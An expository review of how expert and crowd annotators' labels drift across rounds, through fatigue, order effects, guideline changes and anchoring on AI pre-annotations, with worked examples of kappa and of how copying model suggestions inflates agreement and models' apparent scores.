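# How prior exposure to AI changes expert judgments, and how annotation consistency changes over rounds

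## Expert labels, annotation rounds and measures of agreement

Annotation means attaching labels to data, such as a category for a comment, a score for an essay, or an outline around a tumour in a scan. People use these labels to train computer models or to check the models' answers. Doctors reading scans and scientists rating proposals make similar judgments. In all this work, people now often see an AI system's output before giving their own view, and their judgment may shift towards it. Their judgment may also change for other reasons, since people who judge the same material twice quite often disagree with themselves.

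### Annotators and the standard they set

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into labelling (naming the species of a plant in a photograph), evaluation (scoring an essay, or choosing the better of two AI responses) and production (writing a caption for a video). In principle anyone can do this work, but *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) lists the usual groups as researchers, company employees, student assistants, domain experts such as doctors, and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks on online platforms. Project leaders expect the best labels from experts, who are scarce and expensive, whereas crowdworkers are cheap and quick to find. Beck also notes that some groups may be more prone to particular biases than others and that systematic comparisons between groups are lacking, so an experiment on crowdworkers is weak evidence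 about how radiologists label.

Developers train a model on many labeled examples so that it learns to predict the labels of new ones. They then test it on examples they held back, and count a prediction as right when it matches the human label. The same people's judgments are therefore used both to train the model and to test it. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) defines "ground truth", a common term in machine learning, as the labels assumed to be correct. Teams seldom know the true labels, so they instead use "gold labels", which often come from experts and cover only some of the items, or "silver labels", which are typically the majority vote of several annotators.

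Experts and annotators encounter AI output in several ways. In data work it is often a pre-annotation, a label that a model proposes and the annotator accepts or changes. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and describe a broad shift from people producing labels to people checking machine-generated ones. In a clinic, the output is advice that the doctor may follow or ignore. Sometimes people judge the AI output itself, as in *Reliability of AI Agents*, where Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied reviewers who scored 2,611 recordings of an AI agent conducting job interviews.

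Exposure to AI can also come before the judgment being studied. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions. Of these, 21 were faculty and the rest were postdocs, graduate students and research staff. Each time they rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea written by humans, so everyone had already read a batch of AI ideas before the second occasion. Any effect of that earlier reading on later judgments made without the AI would be carryover.

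Annotators commonly work in repeated rounds. In each round they label or rate a set of items, and a later round may repeat some of them. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 annotators looked for techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Ten were psychologists and communication experts, and fifteen were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 texts in one week, about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

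### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that get the same label from two annotators. It flatters them, because two people labelling at random would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here means the rate at which two people would match if each assigned labels at random but kept their own proportions of each label. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

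Suppose two annotators, A and B, sort 100 comments into offensive and inoffensive, and both use the two labels equally often:

| | B: offensive | B: inoffensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: offensive | 34 | 16 |
| A: inoffensive | 16 | 34 |

The two annotators agree on 68 of the 100 comments, labeling 34 "offensive" and 34 "inoffensive". Each annotator uses each label half the time, so by chance both would choose "offensive" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the comments and "inoffensive" for another 25%, giving an expected agreement of 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36, which means their agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

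When one label is rare, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be low even if annotators agree on most items. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), which concerns posts from Myanmar, gives an example in which one of 100 posts is hate speech, one annotator finds it, and the other marks all 100 as harmless. They agree on 99% of the posts, but chance agreement is also 99%, so kappa is zero. Kappa can therefore fall between two rounds just because the later batch has fewer examples of the rare label.

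*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes two other statistics that recur in this literature. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is used for numerical ratings and gives the proportion of their total variance that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error.

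The ICC has several versions, and the choice matters a good deal for studies of change. Some versions require the scores to match, while others require only that they rise and fall together. If a rater adds one point to every score in the second round, a version that requires matching scores drops, but one that doesn't stays at 1, as does an ordinary correlation coefficient.

### Agreement with others and agreement with oneself

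Inter-annotator agreement measures how consistently different people give the same item the same label. Intra-annotator agreement, also called test-retest reliability, measures how consistently one person gives the same item the same label on two occasions. Both use the same statistics, but researchers in language technology almost never report intra-annotator agreement. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched a database of more than 80,000 papers in the field and found 56 that reported it. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers about their annotation projects, and one said of checking one's own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

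Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers in the United States, all native English speakers, label 50 items in each of four language tasks and then label them again two weeks later. Pairs of workers agreed with each other on 66.7% of items. Individual workers agreed with their own earlier labels on 74.2%, so about a quarter of the labels changed. The team had chosen hard items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and easier ones would probably have given higher figures. Still, it makes little sense to expect two people to agree with each other more often than each agrees with their own earlier labels.

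The team also proposed interpreting the two measures together. If annotators disagree with one another but each is consistent over time, the task is probably subjective. If they are also individually inconsistent, the items are ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. The idea is sensible, but the test did not support it. Two postdoctoral researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They barely agreed with each other, and their final classification did not explain the agreement rates.

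### Agreement without accuracy

Annotators can agree and still be wrong, because they may have misread the instructions in the same way or share a false assumption. Beck gives the example of someone who mistakes construction vehicles in satellite images for industrial activity. If both the training data and the test data contain that mistake, the model learns it and the mistake cannot be detected from the test scores. Pre-annotations can also lead annotators to agree on a wrong label if they all accept the same incorrect suggestion.

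Some tasks have no right answer to compare labels with. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold, when several labels may be correct. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, in *VariErr NLI*, call it variation when people choose different labels for valid reasons, and error when the reasons are invalid. Some labels can still be rejected without knowing the right answer. Harvey and colleagues point out that one can reject "strawberry" as a label for a photograph of a tree without knowing the tree's species.

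*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports an extreme case of an expert disagreeing with their own earlier labels. One expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven narrative functions, such as "negotiation" or "return". The reader did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The reader placed the boundaries between segments fairly consistently, with kappa between 0.47 and 0.73 depending on the myth, but assigned the functions much less consistently, with kappa between 0.17 and 0.29, despite having devised the scheme. A single reader is weak evidence about experts in general. There is also no answer key, and there may be no correct labels for a task like this, so nobody can say whether the later readings were better or worse than the earlier ones.

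### Four things that can change between rounds

When a judge gives different answers in a second round, at least four things may have changed, and they need separate measurements.

Zhang and colleagues measured random variation, or scatter without a direction, by showing each researcher the one human-written idea on both occasions without announcing the repeat. The ICC between the two ratings of overall quality was 0.586. From this scatter, they calculated that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 to be confidently considered a real change of view.

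Scatter largely cancels out over many people, but a general change in leniency, the average level of the ratings, does not. The repeated idea's rating rose by 0.44 points on average (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), which is compatible with no shift. The paper's title mentions drift, meaning a systematic change over time in how a person or group judges the same material, but the result is much firmer evidence of scatter than of drift.

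The researchers also tested whether judges changed the weight they gave to different criteria. They scored every idea on overall quality and on eight specific qualities, including originality and clarity, then regressed the overall score on the other eight to see how much each one counted. No weight changed significantly between the two occasions, though with 63 people the study could have missed a modest change.

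Zhang and colleagues did not measure accuracy, which is how well the judgments match the truth. To measure it, they would have had to carry out the research ideas and see which ones worked.

A rater can change in one of these ways without changing in the others. A rater who adds a point to every score has become more lenient, but still ranks the items in the same order and weighs the criteria as before. The scores may have become more accurate, if the rater used to be too harsh, or less accurate. A rater who comes to care more about feasibility and less about originality can keep the same average, because higher scores for feasible ideas can offset lower scores for original ones. Similar totals can also hide changes in individual labels. In the study by Markiewicz and colleagues, annotators assigned 1,821 technique labels in the first round and 1,816 when they repeated the same texts, but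 on average only 65% of the labels for a given technique were kept.

Agreement statistics also do not show whether an annotator's labels have shifted in one direction. An annotator might label 50 of 100 comments offensive and the other 50 inoffensive, then change 16 of the labels a month later. If all 16 go from inoffensive to offensive, the annotator has become stricter, but if eight go each way, the number of offensive labels stays at 50. Raw agreement is 84% and kappa is 0.68 in both cases.

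A reviewer's leniency can also depend on what they are judging. Of the two main reviewers of the AI interviewer, one scored the agent 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other on the overall index. The gap was 1.40 on latency, where reviewers must judge how long a pause is too long, but only 0.13 on the structure of the conversation. The reviewer who gave lower overall scores nevertheless flagged fewer critical failures.

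A group's standard can shift when its membership changes, even if no member changes their mind. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement on whether a text was stigmatising fell from 0.62 to 0.39 between two rounds. A new annotator had joined and saw stigma in 66.7% of the items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two who had stayed on. Similarly, the AI interviewer's raw scores stayed flat from March to August 2026 because the stricter reviewer joined partway through. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who was scoring, they found that the agent had improved. They acknowledge that their adjustment can't distinguish an improvement in the agent from both reviewers relaxing their standards together.

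It is therefore hard to tell from two rounds of labels how AI exposure affects expert judgment. Judgments may change while people can see the AI's output, and some of that change may remain when they later judge without it. They may also change regardless of AI, through random variation, practice, fatigue or new colleagues. Comparing people who see the output with people who do not can measure the first effect. The Duke study had no group that rated only human-written ideas, so even if the 0.44-point rise was real, nobody can tell whether reading AI ideas caused it.

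## Ordinary drift: how consistency changes over rounds without AI suggestions

To show that AI exposure changed someone's labels, researchers need to know how much those labels would have changed anyway. Several annotation projects give a rough idea. In each, people's labels changed as they worked through a long series of items or when they judged the same items twice, though the published descriptions mention no model proposing labels to them.

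### Learning the task

The most detailed evidence comes from the social-influence study by Markiewicz and colleagues, which classes ten psychologists and communication specialists as experts and the other fifteen annotators as non-experts. Two experts and three non-experts annotated each of the 1,021 AI-generated dialogues. They chose from 20 social-influence techniques and described what the persuader wanted, how the other person reacted and the possible consequences of giving in. For 150 of the dialogues, the same five people repeated the annotation roughly three weeks later, after the rest of the dialogues had been annotated.

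An annotator could choose several techniques for one dialogue, so the team compared sets of labels. If two annotators both choose "flattery" and one of them adds "liking", they share one label out of two and count as half in agreement. Calculated this way, Krippendorff's alpha came out as follows:

| | Between annotators, first time | Between annotators, second time | With one's own first labels (mean) |
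| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0.319 | 0.327 | 0.442 |
| Experts | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.514 |
| Non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 | 0.394 |

The overall rise in inter-annotator agreement is not statistically significant, so practice did not bring the annotators noticeably closer together. The authors suggest that practice may have helped the experts agree more, but their rise is also small and based on only ten people. The difference in self-consistency between experts and non-experts is larger, with experts repeating their own labels more often.

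Even the experts were far from perfectly consistent, and Markiewicz and colleagues point out that perfect self-consistency would rule out any gain in competence. Someone who learns to tell two techniques apart has to label some of the old dialogues differently. A low alpha can therefore reflect either learning or carelessness, so the team looked for other signs of learning.

Some of these signs are encouraging. Annotators kept 75% of their labels for "door-in-the-face", which means opening with a request so large that the other person will refuse it, but only 40.8% for the vaguer "liking". They often replaced broad labels with more specific ones. Experts listed more possible consequences per dialogue the second time (3.27, up from 2.28), while non-experts hardly changed. The average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes, and annotators became more certain of their answers.

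The annotators' self-ratings are harder to interpret. They rated themselves as more competent at the end, but on a separate workload questionnaire they rated their performance as worse and their workload as about a fifth higher. The paper attributes this to a stage of learning in which people start to notice their own mistakes, though four weeks of tiring work could produce the same answers.

The team also tested whether the later labels were more useful for training models. They gave a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, 30 example dialogues with either the first or the second set of labels, then had it label the main set. Its overlap with the annotators' majority labels was 0.521 with the first set and 0.536 with the second. With only three examples, the difference almost disappeared. One weakness of the test is that the same 25 people produced the majority labels, and did so after the first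 round. By then they may have settled into shared conventions, and the second set of labels would match those conventions better whether or not they were right.

Experts and non-experts also moved closer together in the number of techniques they labelled per dialogue. Between the two rounds, the experts' average rose from 2.06 to 2.29 and the non-experts' fell from 2.68 to 2.51, so the total number of technique labels hardly changed.

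Markiewicz and colleagues do not mention showing the annotators any model labels. However, each annotator read about 175 other AI-written dialogues between the two rounds, and all five people the team interviewed afterwards said they had become more critical of AI-generated text. The study is therefore a good baseline for the effect of AI suggestions, but a poorer one for the effect of reading AI-written material.

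### Fatigue and speeding up

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three undergraduates who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. After a short training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets. The paper describes no AI suggestions. The students' agreement, measured with a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

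The students also sped up, though this doesn't seem to explain the fall in agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. The steepest fall in agreement, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches, after their speed had levelled off. The students also took about as long over tweets they disagreed on as over tweets they agreed on.

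The authors put more weight on runs of identical labels, which they interpret as a sign that students were labelling on autopilot. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, with the clearest rise for two of the three students. However, randomly shuffling the dataset's final labels would produce runs averaging about 1.6 labels, because most tweets are negative or neutral. The late runs are only a little longer than that, and a batch with a less even mix of tweets would lengthen them even if the students paid full attention.

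The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They also note that the later batches coincided with deadlines and exam preparation, so the students spread their work over more days.

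This explanation is plausible, but early batches had both close timing and high agreement, so timing may be a proxy for something else that changed over the batches. All three students labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another, so they probably often worked side by side. The software hid their labels from each other, but they could still have talked. If they did, some of the early agreement was not independent, and agreement fell partly because they later worked alone.

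Annotators can also tire within a single sitting. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had five trained annotators look for enthymemes (arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion) in tweets about Covid-19 and immigration. The annotators, mostly from a university, worked from scratch over four months. Most found more than two hours a day "excruciating" and said the quality of their work dropped after that. They may have misjudged their own work, but one student in an earlier training phase had also produced streaks of poor answers, particularly towards the end of a set.

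### The order of items

A label can also depend on the items that came before. Beck describes two hate speech experiments that he and his colleagues published in 2022 and 2024. In the 2022 experiment, annotators rated a tweet as less hateful when it followed a more hateful one, which psychologists call a contrast effect. In the 2024 experiment, annotators became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they labelled more tweets. Either fatigue or learning could explain this change.

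For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), paid annotators rated how subjective texts were on a scale from 0 to 100. In an interview, one annotator described something like a contrast effect. After several subjective texts in a row, they felt they had started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts lower. The study did not test this annotator's impression, but the paper cites experiments by other teams that found order effects in ratings of emotional intensity and product reviews.

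Beck recommends presenting items in random order. This keeps position from always biasing the same items in the same direction, but it does not remove the order effect. If each annotator sees a different sequence, a text may follow a rant for one person and a recipe for another, so their ratings will differ more. The same applies to one person who sees the items in a new order in a later round. Randomising the order thus turns a systematic error into random variation, which lowers both inter-annotator and intra-annotator agreement.

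Some projects cannot use a random order. In active learning, a model chooses the items whose labels would improve it most, and Beck warns that this could bring order effects back. The model could then influence people's labels through its choice of items, even if it doesn't suggest any labels.

### New guidelines and discussion

Annotation teams often meet after a round to discuss their disagreements and rewrite the instructions. Pastor and Oostdijk measured agreement during this process. Three master's students in linguistics labelled 156 tweets in four sets and met after each set. On the simple question of whether a tweet contained an enthymeme, alpha started at 0.018, barely better than chance. From the second set onwards, the students had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion. For the third set, the team also specified which political claims counted, and by then alpha had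 reached 0.454.

The improvement is large but has several possible causes. Each new instruction came with a discussion, more practice and a fresh set of tweets, so it is unclear how much the instructions themselves contributed. The narrower definition also changed the task, so people may agree more because the new question is easier, without having become better at answering the original one.

Alpha then fell to 0.310 in the fourth set. The authors attribute the decline to the student whose work deteriorated in streaks, and they excluded this student from the final project. But in that set, this student agreed well with one of the other two (kappa 0.746), so most of the disagreement must have involved the third student. Judging by agreement alone, the third student would have seemed to be the problem, though the excluded student may well have done poor work, as the authors' review found.

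Markiewicz and colleagues took more care to keep discussion from affecting particular labels. They held a question-and-answer session after the first round but used none of the dialogues as examples. But by the second round their annotators had practice and clearer instructions, and the study cannot separate their effects.

In *Annotating the Annotators*, D'Auria, Moro and colleagues (2025) tracked different types of error in a project on persuasion techniques and found that expert feedback corrected some types better than others.

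### New annotators

In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, agreement among the three annotators fell sharply in the third round, and the drop could easily be attributed to the wrong cause because two things had changed. After the second round, the team introduced an explicit rule for distinguishing texts that display stigma from texts that merely discuss it, which was meant to make the annotators more consistent. In the third round, a psychology PhD student also replaced a psychology professor as one of the annotators.

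Anyone looking only at the overall figure might conclude that the rule had backfired. The figures for each pair suggest otherwise:

| Pair | Second round | Third round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two who stayed | 68% | 69% |
| First of them with the third annotator | 70% | 54% |
| Second of them with the third annotator | 85% | 55% |

The two annotators who stayed agreed with each other about as often as before. Overall agreement fell because of the pairs that included the newcomer, who had a much lower threshold for calling a text stigmatising. The rule did not visibly improve the returning pair's agreement, but the two rounds used different texts, which may not have been equally difficult.

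For the second round, the team used GPT-5.2 Pro to pick out texts that probably contained stigma, and for the fourth they chose texts on which three models disagreed. The team does not mention showing the models' verdicts to the annotators, but anyone who knew how the texts were chosen could have expected to find more stigma in them.

### How much self-disagreement is normal

Most of these results concern agreement between people. To measure how far individuals drift, researchers have to give them the same items again, as Gailit and colleagues did with part of their Estonian dataset. Three annotators had scored all 1,000 texts, and four months later two of them scored 250 again. Their new scores correlated more with each other (0.678) than with their own earlier scores (0.579 and 0.419).

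The two annotators' low correlations with their own earlier scores partly reflect how the texts were chosen. The team deliberately selected texts that had caused disagreement. For 220 of the 250, one annotator's first score was more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. Some of those scores were probably slips or passing impressions, which people would be unlikely to repeat. On a second attempt, the scores would tend to move back towards the annotators' usual views and so towards each other, an effect called regression to the mean. Across the whole dataset, the first scores of these two annotators had correlated at 0.627, so the later 0.678 is close to their normal level of agreement.

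The annotators recognised some of the texts but told the researchers that they did not remember the scores they had given. They cannot have copied a model's scores, because the researchers ran GPT-5 on the texts only after the annotators had finished.

The expert who gave segments of the Sumerian myths different functions months later was Shvets, the study's author. In two of the three myths, the two readings followed much the same sequence of functions, but one often started a function a step earlier or later than the other. Kappa treats these small shifts as full disagreements, so the low values for the labels make the readings look less alike than they were. Shvets noticed this pattern before designing the test for it, so it needs to be confirmed with other readers.

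Shvets also had three families of AI models read the same myths, but does not say whether any of their readings came before or between the human ones. The results are therefore not a certain baseline for consistency without AI influence.

The available figures for agreement with oneself are as follows, including those from the crowdworkers whom Abercrombie and colleagues tested:

| Task | Who | Time between rounds | Agreement with oneself |
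| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four language tasks, difficult items | 16 crowdworkers | two weeks | 74.2% of labels |
| Techniques of social influence | 10 experts | about three weeks | alpha 0.514 |
| Techniques of social influence | 15 non-experts | about three weeks | alpha 0.394 |
| Subjectivity, mostly disputed texts | 2 paid annotators | four months | correlations 0.579 and 0.419 |
| Boundaries in myths | 1 expert | five weeks to ten months | kappa 0.47 to 0.73 |
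| Functions in myths | 1 expert | five weeks to ten months | kappa 0.17 to 0.29 |

These scores can't reliably rank the tasks, because the statistics, the intervals and the selection of items all differ. Comparisons within a study are more reliable. The same annotators kept far more of their "door-in-the-face" labels than their "liking" labels, and the same reader was more consistent about where a segment began than about what it meant. In both cases, people were more consistent about concrete features than about interpretations.

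As a rough guide, people change a quarter to a third of their labels when the task is difficult or interpretive. The crowdworkers changed a quarter, and the annotators of social influence changed a third. The researchers at Duke also sometimes rated the same idea differently the second time. For hate speech, *Temporal and second language influence on intra-annotator agreement and stability* found that people agree with themselves significantly less than annotation projects assume. Simple factual labels should be more stable, but none of these studies gives a figure for them.

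If an expert changed a third of their labels on such a task after seeing a model's answers, that alone would not be evidence that the model had any effect. It would be better evidence if the labels moved towards the model's answers, and did so more than the labels of people who had not seen those answers.

### When agreement rises

Annotators can come to agree more often without becoming more accurate. D'Auria and colleagues found that agreement alone was an inadequate check on the labels in their project. The linguistics students may well have improved, because they began with almost no common understanding of what an enthymeme was. But a team that decides to label all sarcastic comments as negative will also agree more often, even though it will mislabel any that are affectionate.

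Seeing someone else's answer has a similar effect. In the final stage of the enthymeme project, two validators reviewed the annotators' work and could either choose an existing answer or write their own. They agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with one another. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the higher agreement to the availability of ready-made answers and do not take it as evidence that the majority was right.

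Agreement can even rise because people stop paying attention. Suppose 10 of 100 comments are hateful. Two careful annotators each find eight of them, with six in common, so they agree on 96 comments. If they later get tired and mark everything as harmless, they agree on all 100 comments but miss every hateful one. The version of kappa used for the Setswana tweets would rise from 0.92 to 1. The hate-speech annotators in Beck's 2024 experiment drifted slightly in this direction, flagging fewer tweets as they went on. Inattention can also lower agreement if tired annotators fall back on different labels or make mistakes on different items.

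To find out what a rise in consistency means, a team can compare the labels from the start and the end with the right answers, if there are any. If there are none, the annotators' reasons may help. An annotator who changes "liking" to something more specific and can point to the line in the dialogue that prompted the change has probably learned something. An annotator who cannot explain the change may also have learned something, but the team can't tell from the label alone.

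## Anchoring: how visible AI suggestions change annotators' labels

Pastor and Oostdijk attributed their validators' high agreement to ready-made answers. Pre-annotation also gives annotators a ready-made answer for every item, supplied by a model. In several experiments, people who saw such suggestions gave labels closer to the model's than people who worked without them did. The usual explanation is anchoring, in which a judgment stays close to a value or label seen first, whatever its source.

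### From suggestion to label

Suppose an annotator is labelling interviews about Covid vaccination and reads, "My sister sent me a study about side effects, so I waited." The available labels include "family and friends", "basing decisions on data" and "mistrust or skepticism". Without an AI suggestion, the annotator has to go through the list and decide which labels apply. If the AI has already suggested "basing decisions on data", the annotator reads that first, looks for support in the quotation, finds the word "study" and keeps the label. The other two labels fit about as well, but nothing prompts the annotator to consider them.

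Psychologists call this one-sided search confirmation bias. It should matter most for ambiguous items, where annotators could find support for several labels and the suggestion determines which one they check. An annotator who disagrees with a suggestion can edit it, but editing takes effort, and the result may still keep part of what the model proposed.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons why annotators keep a suggested label, adapted from research on survey coding, where one person checks codes that another has assigned. People want to save effort, they use mental shortcuts, they may like or trust the source, and they expect a system to follow some logic, so even an odd label seems to have a reason. Trust in the source is closer to deference than to anchoring. Deference and anchoring can lead to the same final label, so most of these experiments can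 show that suggestions changed people's labels, but not why.

The effect on the overall distribution of labels is easy to calculate in a simple case. If annotators copy the model on a random fraction *c* of the items and judge the rest as they would have done alone, then for any label:

share with suggestions = (1 − *c*) × share when working alone + *c* × model's share

If annotators would apply a label to 10% of items on their own, the model applies it to 30%, and they copy the model half the time, the label ends up on 20% of items. Agreement between annotators also rises, because two people who copy the same suggestion always match.

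### A large experiment with crowdworkers

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they had recorded their hypotheses in advance. They used quotations from two sets of recorded community conversations, one in New York about Covid and vaccination and one in Boston about life in the city. Crowdworkers from the United States and Britain, all with at least some college education, chose from 20 labels for the New York quotations and 41 for the Boston ones. Each person worked in only one of seven groups:

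| Conversations | Model | How the suggestions appeared | Average seconds per quotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | none | no suggestions | 54.3 |
| New York | GPT-4 | list under the quotation | 78.0 |
| New York | GPT-4 | list described as coming from AI | 78.8 |
| New York | GPT-4 | highlighted among the answer options | 66.2 |
| New York | Llama 3.1 | list under the quotation | 91.1 |
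| Boston | none | no suggestions | 72.2 |
| Boston | GPT-4 | list under the quotation | 84.4 |

The design helps explain why two versions of the paper give different numbers of participants. Each group labelled 200 quotations, with five people per quotation, which makes 7,000 annotations in total. At 20 quotations per person, that requires 350 people, the number Schroeder and colleagues give in the abstract of the conference version. The "four conditions" in that abstract are presumably working alone and the three ways of showing suggestions. The preprint reports 410 people and more than 7,000 annotations. It also reports that some people completed fewer than 20 quotations because of task reassignments, which probably accounts for most of the extra 60 people. Neither total applies to every result, because the times in the table cover only people who completed at least 16 quotations, and the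 comparisons of majority labels use exactly five people per quotation.

The groups that saw suggestions took longer on average, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community, but their actual understanding did not measurably change. Every annotator answered two check questions on which earlier workers had almost all agreed. The failure rate was 11.6% overall and did not differ significantly between groups.

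Annotators chose many more of GPT-4's proposed labels when they could see them. On the New York quotations, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of these labels when people worked alone, and between 81% and 87% in the groups that saw them. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, and was highest in the group that saw the labels already highlighted.

Annotators found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI, and they adopted most of them either way. This is consistent with anchoring, which should not depend on the source, but it does not rule out deference. The instructions said that annotators could use the suggested labels to help them, so even an unattributed list may have looked like advice from someone who knew the task.

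The suggestions would also change some conclusions about the conversations. Annotators working alone applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotations, which made it the rarest of three personal motives for decisions about vaccination. With GPT-4's suggestions listed under the quotations, the annotators applied it to 19, and it tied for second. A health department could decide to publish more statistics based on the second set of labels, though the first set gave little reason to.

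Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against both sets of labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that match the human ones with the share of human labels that the model finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' answers were identical in both comparisons, so the increases came entirely from differences in the human labels.

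The inflation varied widely between labels. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for "health education and support" but stayed at 0.81 for discussion of a post-pandemic future. People and model already agreed about that second label, so the suggestions could change little. The two models' labels also matched each other more closely than either model's matched the people's. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. Labels made with one model's help may therefore inflate other models' scores too, although the experiment did not test this directly.

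These quotations have no known correct labels, and crowdworkers' agreement on them was only low to medium even before the main experiment. The labels of people working alone are therefore a noisy standard. The authors also say that specialists might respond differently to suggestions.

### Agreement without independence

A made-up example with known right answers shows how copying affects the usual measures. Two annotators and a model sort comments into two equally common categories. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

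If the annotators work alone, they are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of comments and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Two wrong answers always match when there are only two categories, so the annotators agree on 68% of comments and kappa is 0.36, as in the earlier example with offensive comments.

Now suppose each annotator copies the model on a random half of the comments. Both copy it on a quarter of the comments, so they always agree on those. On the other three quarters, at least one judges independently, and they agree 68% of the time, as before. Overall, they agree on 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 76% of the comments, and kappa rises to 0.52. Neither annotator has become more accurate, because the model's labels and their own are both right 80% of the time.

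Copying also makes the model seem to have improved. Measured against the labels of one annotator working alone, the model's accuracy appears to be 68%, which is too low because the annotator's mistakes are counted as the model's. When the annotator copies some of the model's labels, the model matches all of those and 68% of the rest, so its accuracy appears to be 84%, which is too high.

| | Working alone | Copying the model half the time |
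| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of each annotator | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 76% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Model's apparent accuracy against one annotator | 68% | 84% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of five annotators | 94% | 86% |

The last row shows the most serious harm. Five people who work independently seldom make the same mistake on the same comment, so their majority vote is much more accurate than any one of them. If they all copy the same model half the time, they share its mistakes. On a comment the model gets wrong, each annotator then has only a 40% chance of being right, and the majority is usually wrong. A team that pays five people per item loses much of the reliability it paid for, even as its agreement figures improve.

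*JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control when people and AI label data together, warns that methods that assume independent judgments can count agreement caused by a shared bias as strong evidence that a label is correct. The problem is older than language models, since a 2010 study cited by Beck and colleagues found that people's mistakes are more systematic when they correct pre-annotations than when they label from scratch.

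Real annotators copy selectively. They may copy the model mainly when it is right, which also raises accuracy, or mainly on hard items where it is often wrong.

### Experts and returning annotators

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) was an early test with experts. Four policy experts analysed interviews about AI policy in India, with suggestions from a version of GPT-4. They first drew up lists of topics. The two who worked without the model produced a joint list of 27, while the two who saw the model's 22 topics merged or removed most of them and ended up with 12. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of these were not on the model's list, including "policing and surveillance", which the annotators firmly defended.

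In the second stage, each expert assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of one interview without help, and to those of another with the model's assignments on screen. The average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. The model's apparent precision, the share of its labels that the expert also gave, rose from 44% to 71%. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts became much faster, from 96 to 225 words a minute, excluding one expert whose work was interrupted.

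For all four interviews, experts agreed with the model more often when they saw its suggestions. But the study had only four experts, and each interview's labels with and without suggestions came from different people. The paper's significance test also treats every paragraph as a separate observation, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The study suggests that AI suggestions can influence even experts, but it cannot show whether experts are less susceptible than crowdworkers.

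Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, studied the same annotators over two rounds of labelling English social media comments about the housing market. The annotators labelled how worried the writer was, what affected affordability, and what made the situation better or worse. They worked alone in the first round and corrected a language model's pre-annotations in the second, when their agreement was much higher. The distribution of labels also changed significantly between rounds, as did the combinations of labels that appeared together.

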